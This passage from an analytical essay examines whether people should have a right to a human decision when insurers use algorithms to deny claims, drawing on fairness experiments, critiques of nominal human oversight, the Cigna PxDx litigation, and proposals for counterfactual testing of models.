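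Participants placed some value on a hearing before a machine. In the second experiment, they rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision about as fair as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that it could close the fairness gap. But there is no sign that the gap narrowed when human and algorithm were compared on equal terms. The human's lead was about 0.65 points when both held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did. It was 0.62 when both decisions were interpretable and 0.54 when neither was. These slight increases could be due to chance. An insurer might use hearings and interpretable decisions to make an automated denial seem as fair as an unexplained letter from an adjuster who never spoke to the claimant, but the results don't suggest that it would seem as fair as a denial from an adjuster who listened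 and explained.

To find out why people preferred the human, the researchers also estimated how much of the gap in the second experiment could be explained by four beliefs about the decision maker. Perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3% and perceived thoroughness for 27.3%. The belief that the decision maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and the belief that John felt he could voice his arguments accounted for only 2.0%. This complicates Schwarcz's argument, because people seem to have worried mainly that the machine would do the job badly, and better machines could remove that worry.

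The breakdown is less damaging than it looks. It depends on strong assumptions about cause and effect that Chen and colleagues admit they cannot verify. The question about voice concerned John's opportunity to speak, which the story had largely settled by giving or denying him a hearing. And "thoroughness" meant considering all the relevant facts, which is close to what Schwarcz says a claimant loses when nobody reads her file.

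*Algorithms in the court* describes other experiments with mixed results. Some found that people regard algorithms as less fair than humans, while others found that perceived fairness depends on the task.

### When a person decides with a machine's help

Claims staff usually work alongside software, so it may be more useful to compare different ways of combining the two. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, gave 1,800 people stories about bail and sentencing in which a human judge either relied on expertise alone or used AI to some degree. Participants generally saw the judges who relied on expertise alone as more legitimate. Schwarcz cites this result but leaves out that Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more, and saw them as fairer, than White and Hispanic participants did.

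Fine and colleagues mention a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Their experiment does not show that this distrust explains the difference, but a human decision maker probably reassures people less when they expect that person to be biased. A right to a human decision may therefore be worth less to some of the claimants who most need protection.

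In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), a Dutch team, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, studied a setting closer to a claims office, a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists. Many liked the idea of software screening the reports, but wanted a civil servant to correct its errors and hear the owner's side. The team then surveyed 223 people online. Some read that an AI system would decide whether to send the owner a warning letter. Others read that the system would only flag properties, and a civil servant would weigh its output and decide.

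Participants thought much better of the arrangement with the civil servant. The difference between the two arrangements accounted for 32% of the variation in perceptions of the decision maker's ability, 24% for integrity, and 18% for benevolence, or goodwill toward the owner. Overall fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher with the civil servant on a seven-point scale. That gap is more than double the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although the settings differ too much for a close comparison.

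Even with the civil servant involved, people did not see the process as benevolent. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its benevolence at −0.49 on average, compared with −1.68 for the fully automated process. Perceived ability and integrity predicted whether people thought the process was fair, but perceived benevolence had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other two. As in the experiments on judges, people seem to have wanted a human largely because they expected better decisions.

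Two earlier experiments found no significant benefit from adding a human to supervise an automated process, whether that person checked every decision or only the uncertain ones. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that their result differed partly because they told participants explicitly that the civil servant made the final decision. If so, people are reassured by believing that a person decides, and a claimant who receives a signed letter usually can't check whether one did.

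### Whether the attitudes will last

Schwarcz anticipates the reply that people may get used to machines. Some already feel understood by them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages from AI made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which summarizes what appears to be the same experiment, reports that recipients felt equally heard by AI and by people when both kinds of message were accurately labeled, so the two effects apparently canceled out.

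The effect of the label may fade. Wakslak herself said that the effects could change (reported in Labroots, 2024). But there is also evidence of a more stubborn preference for humans. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people still opted for a human when they had the choice.

Schwarcz's main answer is that being comforted by a machine is fundamentally different from being subject to its decision. Someone who confides in a chatbot keeps control of her life and can ignore what it tells her. An insurer that refuses a claim exercises power over something she has paid for, at a time she did not choose and through a process she does not control. The distinction is morally persuasive and a good reason not to treat studies of emotional support as evidence about denials, but it is not a basis for predicting how people will feel about automated denials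 in 20 years.

None of these experiments can establish a lasting right to a human decision. They record how people, mostly in the United States, reacted to short written scenarios or messages. Chen and colleagues collected their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. No participant in the experiments on judges or holiday rentals had lost a claim of their own. Much of the preference for humans also seems to depend on beliefs about accuracy and competence, so it could weaken if people came to think machines decided better.

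If people now lose trust in insurance when machines refuse their claims, a legislature still has a reason to require human review, and could repeal the requirement if attitudes changed. A permanent right would have to rest on the moral claim that nobody should lose a benefit through a judgment no person has made. The insurer's duties also depend on which justification is used. A reviewer's signature may be enough to keep the public's trust as long as claimants believe she read the file, but a signature alone gives them none of the consideration that Schwarcz says they are owed.

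## The case against relying on a human reviewer

A human reviewer protects claimants only if she notices the software's errors and can act on them. Several scholars doubt that reviewers usually manage this. The three main critics object that a reviewer who can't do the job makes a poor system look safe, and that she may take the blame when it fails. None of them proposes leaving decisions to software alone.

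### Oversight that people may be unable to perform

Green (2022) makes the broadest case against human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight sets of guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk-assessment tools. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. A nurse who sees an estimate of seventeen days and decides whether to stop payment is overseeing the algorithm in this sense, but the executive who bought the software is not.

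Green argues that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask, such as catch mistaken or biased predictions. He then argues that this failure makes the policies harmful. An agency can adopt an error-prone algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by promising that an employee will check the results. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its vendor can shift responsibility for mistakes to that employee.

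He also explains that lawmakers find the idea so attractive because a human reviewer seems to offer both the consistency they expect from algorithms and the attention to individual circumstances they expect from people. But the two aims conflict, because the nurse can act on a patient's circumstances only by departing from the estimate, which makes decisions less consistent.

The second part of the argument depends on what would happen without the policy. Weak review does harm if the agency would otherwise have had to repair or abandon the algorithm, but it may still be better than none if the agency would have run the algorithm unsupervised. Green's critique is therefore strongest as an argument for a stricter rule, which is how he uses it. He writes about government, but some of the policies he surveyed also cover private bodies, and he thinks much of his analysis applies to them too.

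Crootof and colleagues describe a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap," named after lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." A lawmaker falls into this trap when she adds a person to handle the unusual cases that software handles badly, and expects to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human and a machine working together form a new system with its own problems. For example, a nurse who mostly approves the software's estimates gets less practice than one who assesses every patient herself, and may lose the skill she was included for.

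The third critic is Elish, who co-coined the term "liability sponge." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone," the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to take over.

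A doctor who signs thousands of denials prepared by software is in a similar position to the pilots, except that they had to act within minutes of an unexpected failure, while she signs routinely and could in principle refuse. How much blame she deserves depends on the consequences she would have faced for refusing.

### How a reviewer comes to agree

A reviewer can end up agreeing with software for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

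One problem is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have already seen. Suppose the nurse would have estimated from the therapy notes alone that the woman with the broken hip needed 24 days. If the nurse sees the model's estimate of 17 days first, she may settle on 20. An insurer could reduce this effect by requiring her to record her own estimate before she sees the model's, although that takes longer.

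Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The nurse might read about the fall on the ninth day and assume the model had already accounted for it. Or she might never look for a fall because the software raised no alert. Telling her to be careful may not help much if she cannot know which facts the model used.

These two effects also weaken the argument from later justification. A nurse who accepted the estimate could sincerely write down her reasons and defend them under cross-examination. She and the jury might both be unable to tell that she would have decided differently if she had never seen the estimate.

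Other pressures come from how the insurer organizes the work. Agreeing with the algorithm may take one click, while overriding it may require a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. Since few patients appeal, the nurse also rarely hears about the denials she should have stopped, but her managers can see every extra day of care she approved.

Speed targets add to this. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed requests for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on these decisions. Day said she kept finding errors in the files nurses prepared for her, including the wrong name, body part or disease. One file listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost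 certain denial. She said her bosses put her on a performance plan, told her to work faster and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job.

This is one former employee's account, and people, not software, prepared the files. But it shows that a reviewer can be good at catching errors and still face pressure to stop looking for them. Managers can also set targets for agreement with an algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that staff risked discipline if patients' stays differed from nH Predict's projections by more than 1%.

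### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known example of nominal review in insurance is PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), Cigna's program for matching treatment codes to diagnosis codes. The program pays a bill automatically if Cigna's coverage policies list the diagnosis as a good reason for the test or treatment. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

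*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that Cigna's doctors rejected claims on medical grounds without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her about 20 hours at the average speed.

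One of the 60,000 came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a vitamin D test because of persistent bone pain. Cigna refused to pay the $350, saying the test was not "medically necessary." The blood test had confirmed the deficiency his physician suspected, but a program that compares codes would not have taken that result into account unless the codes reflected it.

Cigna disputes much of this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, that speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap services. Cigna says the review denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports the company's statements that PxDx covered about 50 services and that mismatched claims went to a doctor for individual review in groups of no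 more than 50. The company also said that doctors could resubmit incorrectly coded claims and patients could appeal.

Limiting each group to 50 claims does not resolve the complaint about speed, because at 1.2 seconds per claim a doctor would finish a full group in one minute. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes an interview in which a former Cigna doctor gave a lower figure of ten seconds for 50 claims.

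PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one, because it checks codes against a list. But this matters less than Cigna's reply implies. Cigna's better defense is that checking a list requires no medical judgment. Its former chief medical officer, who helped design PxDx, said it let the company cheaply identify claims it was entitled to deny, according to court papers quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* adds that Medicare and many other insurers have similar coding rules. It also objects that ProPublica's article left out the diagnosis codes submitted with van Terheyden's test, which readers need to judge whether the denial resulted from a billing mistake.

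These are fair points about the rule, but they don't explain the doctor's signature. If a mismatch is a clerical matter, Cigna could have returned the bill and asked for a corrected code. Instead, it told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, in a letter that a doctor signed.

PxDx is also poor evidence of automation bias. A doctor who spends about a second on a claim has no time to weigh the evidence and then defer to the machine. The case supports Green's second point better than his first, since Cigna could present the doctor's signature as medical review whether or not its doctors were capable of reviewing the claims properly.

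### The lawsuit over PxDx

The article led to *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action that patients filed in California in July 2023. Most of the evidence about PxDx remains untested. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California assessed the patients' allegations, mostly taking them as true, in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

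Drozd did decide one factual matter against three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter and that these three had never received one. They offered no evidence to the contrary, so he held that they could not challenge the use of PxDx. The table shows what happened to each claim.

| Claim | Ruling in March 2025 | Who could continue |
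|---|---|---|
| Benefits owed under ERISA | Dismissed, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment | Nobody |
| Breach of an administrator's duties under ERISA | Allowed to proceed | Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas |
| Violation of California's unfair competition law | Allowed to proceed in part | Dababneh and Abbas |

The second claim concerned a promise in Cigna's plans that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. Drozd rejected that argument, even assuming he owed deference to Cigna's interpretation. He wrote that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." The third claim relied on a California law that lets only qualified health professionals issue such denials. Drozd observed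 that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling complicates Green's claim that requirements for human oversight protect institutions. A written promise of human review and a statute requiring it gave patients their grounds for suing, and the judge, Drozd, was willing to examine whether a reviewer's signature reflected a real review. The statute also applied to employer plans. Drozd held that it fell within ERISA's exception for state laws that regulate insurance, partly because it prevents Californians from buying cheaper coverage that lacks professional review.

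But the requirements did little until journalists obtained Cigna's internal records. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx and says he learned what it meant from the 2023 article. By then it was too late for him to sue over the benefits or under the California law.

Cigna (2025), in its answer to the complaint, denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that the company had violated ERISA. Abdulhussein Abbas left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch as the only named plaintiffs. Later that month, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, sharing the testimony with a similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

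On October 30, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that patients, apparently in this case, had asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million people. The parties proposed finishing their arguments about the class in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

### What happens when people really do review

PxDx can't show how well a reviewer performs when she has time to think. The nearest evidence from real decisions comes from the criminal courts, where many American judges see a computed risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence. Judges frequently override the scores, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, concluded that the scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions.

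This suggests that people don't always defer to software, but it doesn't show that they review it well, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence about when overrides improve decisions or worsen them. A judge may have information the tool lacks, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse, but may also be reacting to the defendant's manner in court or be tired.

Deference is not always desirable either. One way to measure a risk tool's quality is to take pairs of people, only one of whom later missed court or was arrested again, and count how often the tool gave that person the higher score. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six tools used for bail scored between 64% and 73%, where guessing would score 50%. A judge who regularly disagrees with such a tool is therefore not obviously making a mistake.

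The findings transfer only partly to insurance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, and most of the studies they reviewed come from American criminal justice. Judges also have far more independence than claims staff. Unlike a judge, a nurse whose manager counts how often she overrides the algorithm has reasons to agree with it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments covering a wider range of tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as a claims reviewer does, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

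The same analysis found that people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. The earlier result differs because it compares the pair with whichever partner does better alone. Pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. So a nurse is more likely to improve a decision that depends on facts missing from the model's data, such as a recent fall, than one where the model has all the relevant information and uses it more consistently than she does.

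An insurer can't tell from averages across such varied tasks whether its own reviewers help. These averages also usually weight every mistake equally, though mistakes in claims probably aren't equally serious.

### When an imperfect reviewer is worth having

An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of mistake matters. Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong and 9,000 are sound. Reviewers examine them all and correct 400 of the wrong ones, but also reverse 450 of the sound ones and pay claims that the policy doesn't cover.

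Wrongful denials fall from 1,000 to 600, but the reviewers add 450 wrongful payments, so total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,050. Someone who counted only total errors would conclude that the company should dismiss its reviewers.

That conclusion follows only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Review prevents 400 wrongful denials but causes 450 wrongful payments, so a wrongful denial must be at least 450/400, or 1.125, times as bad as a wrongful payment for review to be worthwhile.

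The case of the woman with the broken hip easily meets that condition. A wrongful denial may send her home before she can safely climb the stairs, while a wrongful payment spreads the cost of a few days' care across everyone in the plan. It is less clear that a $350 blood test the patient has already had meets it. An error in that case mostly determines who pays, although $350 matters more to one patient than to a large insurer.

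Paying reviewers raises the value each correction must have to justify review. If each review costs $10 and each wrongful payment does $1,000 of harm, 10,000 reviews cost $100,000 in wages and 450 wrongful payments do $450,000 of harm. Each of the 400 corrections must then be worth at least $1,375 for review to break even.

The threshold also depends on how good the software is. The next table, again with invented numbers, leaves out wages. Reviewers still catch 40% of wrong denials and mistakenly reverse 5% of sound ones.

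| Wrong denials among 10,000 | Corrected | Sound denials reversed | Total errors after review | How many times worse a wrongful denial must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 490 | 610 | 6.125 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 | 1.125 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 350 | 2,150 | 0.29 |

Review helps most when the software is bad. Accurate software leaves reviewers few errors to find and many chances to introduce new ones. This partly supports Green's view that having a reviewer is no excuse for adopting a poor algorithm. Even in the bottom row, 1,800 people lose benefits they were owed.

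The example also shows who pays for the reviewers' mistakes. People who review only proposed denials can stop a denial or let it through, but they can't create one, so any new errors they make favor claimants, at least until higher costs raise premiums. But the insurer loses money on every wrongful payment and saves money on any wrongful denial that nobody contests, so it may regard even accurate reviewers as an expense.

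### What the critics would require instead

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to write a justification showing that the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency proposed human oversight, the justification would also need evidence that people can perform the oversight and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process. The agency could not use an algorithm that violated basic rights or was untrustworthy, even with a human in charge.

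Crootof and colleagues would keep more room for human review, but would regulate the whole system in which the reviewer works. In their view, lawmakers should first decide what the reviewer is there to do, then learn from railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators consider equipment design, the limits of human attention and the organization around the operator. In a claims office, that might mean showing the nurse the therapy notes before the estimate, limiting how many files she handles in an hour, and forbidding managers to penalize her for overrides.

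Elish mostly diagnoses the problem rather than proposing rules. The diagnosis suggests that responsibility should follow control, so an insurer that gives a doctor one minute to review 50 claims should itself be responsible for the result.

Of these proposals, Green's demand for evidence would change insurers' practice the most. An insurer could meet it by having independent doctors decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's output, then comparing their decisions with those of its own reviewers. The insurer could then estimate the two rates in the example, the share of wrong denials that reviewers catch and the share of correct ones they reverse. These estimates would be rough because the doctors would sometimes disagree about whether care was necessary.

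His requirement of public approval is harder to apply to a private company. State insurance regulators could perhaps approve the software on the public's behalf, but they would need access to test results and override records that insurers now treat as confidential.

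## The case that courts can examine the algorithm itself

An expert can rerun a claims decision made by software with one fact changed and everything else the same, if the insurer has kept the program and the data. A nurse who denied a claim can testify about it, but nobody can have her repeat the decision under those conditions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that such testing should make discrimination easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided the law makes companies keep the right records. If the same holds for insurance claims, a court could test an automated denial even with nobody to cross-examine, and the argument from later justification would be much weaker.

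### What an expert can do with a program

People often give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. A manager accused of rejecting a woman because of her sex may lie, or may not know why he preferred someone else. If he says he wanted "good workers," it is hard to establish what he counted as good, or what he would have done if she had been a man.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are opaque too, since nobody can tell what a complex program will do just by reading its code. But a court seldom needs to read the code. An expert can run the program on altered inputs, or on thousands of old cases, and record the results.

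The expert can also examine how people built the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener," the program that scores each new case, from the "trainer," the procedure that produces the screener from past cases. Whoever sets up the trainer has to choose which outcome to predict, which information to use and which past cases to include. A lawyer can ask about these choices without following the model's arithmetic.

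Suppose developers trained a model to predict nursing-home stays using the lengths of earlier patients' stays. If the insurer had cut some of those stays short by denying coverage, they would lower the estimates for new patients, and the insurer might mistake its own past denials for evidence of how much care people need. A lawyer could discover this by asking what outcome the developers trained the model to predict. It would be much harder to show that a nurse had learned the same bias from her colleagues.

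These advantages depend on rules that Kleinberg and colleagues were only proposing. They want companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

The argument also suits some lawsuits better than others. In a discrimination case, the court often has to decide whether the result would have been different for someone of another sex or race, and rerunning the program can help answer that. Rerunning it can't settle a contract claim, where the question is whether the patient still needed skilled care. Testing is more useful in a bad-faith suit, because it could show that the program's estimates never changed when a patient fell, which would make them a poor basis for refusing to pay.

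### How well people understand human decisions

People may prefer human decision makers partly because they overestimate how well anyone understands how humans decide. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022), an article for the British Psychological Society, describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about an expert or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. They said they understood the expert's process better than the algorithm's.

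The researchers asked other participants to explain how the decision would be made before rating their understanding. Ratings fell for both the expert and the algorithm, but they fell further for the expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. People seem to assume that experts think much like they do. Asking participants to consider how they differed from a radiologist made them less confident that they understood the radiologist, but the same exercise did not change their ratings of an algorithm.

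A juror might similarly accept a nurse's explanation because she can imagine making the same decision, whether or not it is true. But the experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision maker who had not yet told them anything, and cross-examination gives jurors more information than that. Young adds that the researchers' case for tolerating opaque algorithms depends on those algorithms being more accurate than people, which somebody would have to show in each field.

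Human decisions can also be less consistent than they appear. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In matched cases with similar recorded facts, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

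Yet most of the magistrates were fairly predictable individually. For 17 of the 21, a simple formula matched at least 85% of decisions, once the researchers had set aside the roughly 18% of cases that no good formula could explain. The researchers read the records of 100 of those unexplained cases, and every one involved a mistake on a form, a criminal history outside the county, or a detail missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. Cases that looked alike in the data may therefore have differed in ways that mattered, so the 55% probably overstates how arbitrary the system is. Manchanda and colleagues do not propose replacing judges, and they say people are always needed to correct an algorithm's mistakes.

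Their study shows that researchers can also check human decisions in bulk if they have enough records. But they could not give the same magistrate the same case with one fact changed.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to comparing software with fallible people for a different reason. They argue that automation tends to favor information that is easy to quantify, and that this changes the decision itself. A nursing-home model might use the patient's age and the number of stairs she can climb, but not her therapist's remark that she is afraid to walk alone. Rerunning the model shows how it responds to the facts it receives, but someone who knows the patient has to point out what is missing.

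### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and would instead let people enforce a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in court. In the usual statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of the patients it gives a 70% chance of going home within 17 days, about 70% should do so. Huq's right is broader and also covers due process, privacy and equality.

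Calibration alone would give a patient little protection. If 70% of hip fracture patients go home within 17 days, a model that assigns each of them a 70% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish a patient who has just fallen from one who is already climbing stairs.

Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgment. The first limit may apply to claims software. A developer can measure how long patients stayed more easily than how long they needed to stay, so an insurer that uses actual stays as a substitute for needed stays may be predicting the wrong thing. Huq also confines his argument to the state, so it would apply to a government benefits agency but would need further argument to apply to a private insurer.

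Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues that review should focus on how well the system performs overall, because individual appeals can add errors. In its example, wealthy parents challenge low grades that their children deserved, and fallible officials raise them. On this view, people are entitled to be assessed by a well-calibrated instrument more than they are entitled to a correct decision.

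That is hard to accept for insurance. The woman with the broken hip has been promised the care her plan covers, and her insurer owes it to her even if its model is accurate for nearly everyone else. Huq's right could let her also complain about a bad model, but it could not replace her claim to the benefit. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more loosely, as a right to better decisions whether people or machines make them, which would suit insurance better.

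### Testing one denial

Counterfactual testing means rerunning a decision system with one input changed to see whether the result changes. Suppose a model estimated that the woman would need 17 days of care, and the insurer stopped paying on that basis. Her lawyer obtains the inputs and finds that the entry for falls since admission is zero, although she fell on the ninth day. An expert then runs the model three times, with these invented results:

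| Run | Input changed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 17 days |
| 2 | Falls since admission, from 0 to 1 | 23 days |
| 3 | Postal code, to one in a wealthier area | 19 days |

Run 1 checks that the expert has the right program. If it did not return 17 days, the model, inputs or settings would be different, and the other runs would prove little.

Run 2 suggests that omitting the fall reduced the estimate by six days. An estimate that stayed at 17 would also have helped her, because it would have suggested that the model didn't account for falls in a patient like her. The lawyer could then have asked who at the insurer did account for them.

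A postal code has no direct effect on how a bone heals, so the insurer should have to explain the two extra days in run 3. The explanation may be innocent, for instance that the model's data included few patients from that area, or the postal code may be standing in for income or race. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a model with no information about race can still use facts that correlate with it, so changing one entry may not reveal the whole effect.

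Changing one input at a time can also describe an unrealistic patient. Someone who has fallen often walks less well afterward, so the expert should also try changing the fall and the mobility score together. If a nurse made the final decision, the test shows what estimate she would have seen, not what she would have decided.

None of this is possible unless the insurer has preserved:

- the exact version of the model that produced the estimate;
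- the inputs as the program received them, including any errors, since the medical chart may have changed;
- the settings, such as a threshold below which the program proposed a denial;
- the original output, and a record of what staff did with it.

For a language model, the settings include the full instructions it received and any documents supplied with the claim. The expert must also run each version many times, because language models normally choose each word partly by chance and can give different answers for the same file.

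Suppose the model recommends denial in 62 of 100 runs on the original file, and in 35 of 100 runs on a version that adds the fall. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 40, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A single run of each file could easily have shown no difference. The results on the original file are troubling even without the comparison, because 38 of the 100 runs did not recommend denial. The patient could argue that her care depended on which answer the model happened to produce.

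### Whether access to evidence wins cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examines what happens when people challenge algorithmic decisions with and without such evidence. He argues that laws and researchers have focused on explaining decisions, but someone can fully understand a decision and still have no way to show that it was wrong. He identifies five ways a challenge can fail. The examples here are invented.

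| Failure | Example from a claim |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The insurer refuses to pay and gives no reason |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter says the patient has recovered, but she cannot check the data or test the estimate |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove an error but has nowhere to appeal |
| A forum without standards | An appeal officer may decide however he likes |
| Standards without a remedy | The insurer admits the error and still does not pay |

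Stewart then collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, over jobs, housing, credit, health care, policing, public benefits and online platforms. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. In the appendix, he also counts some policy changes as successes.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success among resolved cases |
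|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full access did slightly worse than those with partial access because of six cases against online platforms. Stewart says all six failed because of Section 230, a US law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post. He concludes that a challenger must first obtain the evidence and then persuade a court that the law recognizes the claim.

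The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. Among people who had access to evidence, 92% to 94% succeeded whether the organization had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. Four cases are far too few to show that explanations are useless.

As Stewart says, the large differences between the rows also don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants drop cases when the evidence is against them, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

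A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 claimants have strong cases and all win, 100 have weak cases and all lose, and evidence changes no one's result. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, 90% of claimants with access win, compared with 10% of those without it. Those figures are close to Stewart's, even though access has no effect in the example.

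Losing may sometimes cause the lack of access. If a judge dismisses a lawsuit before discovery, the claimant never sees the evidence. In his notes, Stewart attributes three of the failures without access, all against Uber or Lyft, to arbitration, which kept those disputes out of court. One of his coding rules also makes the connection harder to interpret. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-founded complaint could itself count as access.

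Stewart also coded every case alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer 94% of the time about access and 96% about the outcome. This shows that he was consistent, but another researcher might have coded the cases differently.

The data also contain errors. The main table lists 11 resolved cases without access, while two other tables list 13. The text describes three failures as cases where the challengers had access, but the appendix lists all three as having none. The successes include Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring tool after an internal audit, which was not a legal victory. The appendix also appears to list the dispute over Cigna's PxDx twice, once with full access and once with partial access.

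None of the resolved cases in the appendix concerns a private insurer's refusal to pay a claim, which is the study's main limitation for insurance. The disputes with UnitedHealth, Humana, Cigna and Lemonade were all unresolved. The nearest resolved cases are about public benefits, including successful challenges to Medicaid algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas. The study gives reasonable support for the claim that people rarely win without evidence, but it is not a basis for predicting how often denied policyholders would win if they had evidence.

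### A right to test the system before suing

Stewart proposes letting people run counterfactual tests themselves, without first filing a lawsuit. Anyone harmed by a decision in which an algorithm played a material part could request access within 30 days. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings. If a change that shouldn't matter turned a refusal into an approval, or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds to appeal. The organization would then have to justify the difference.

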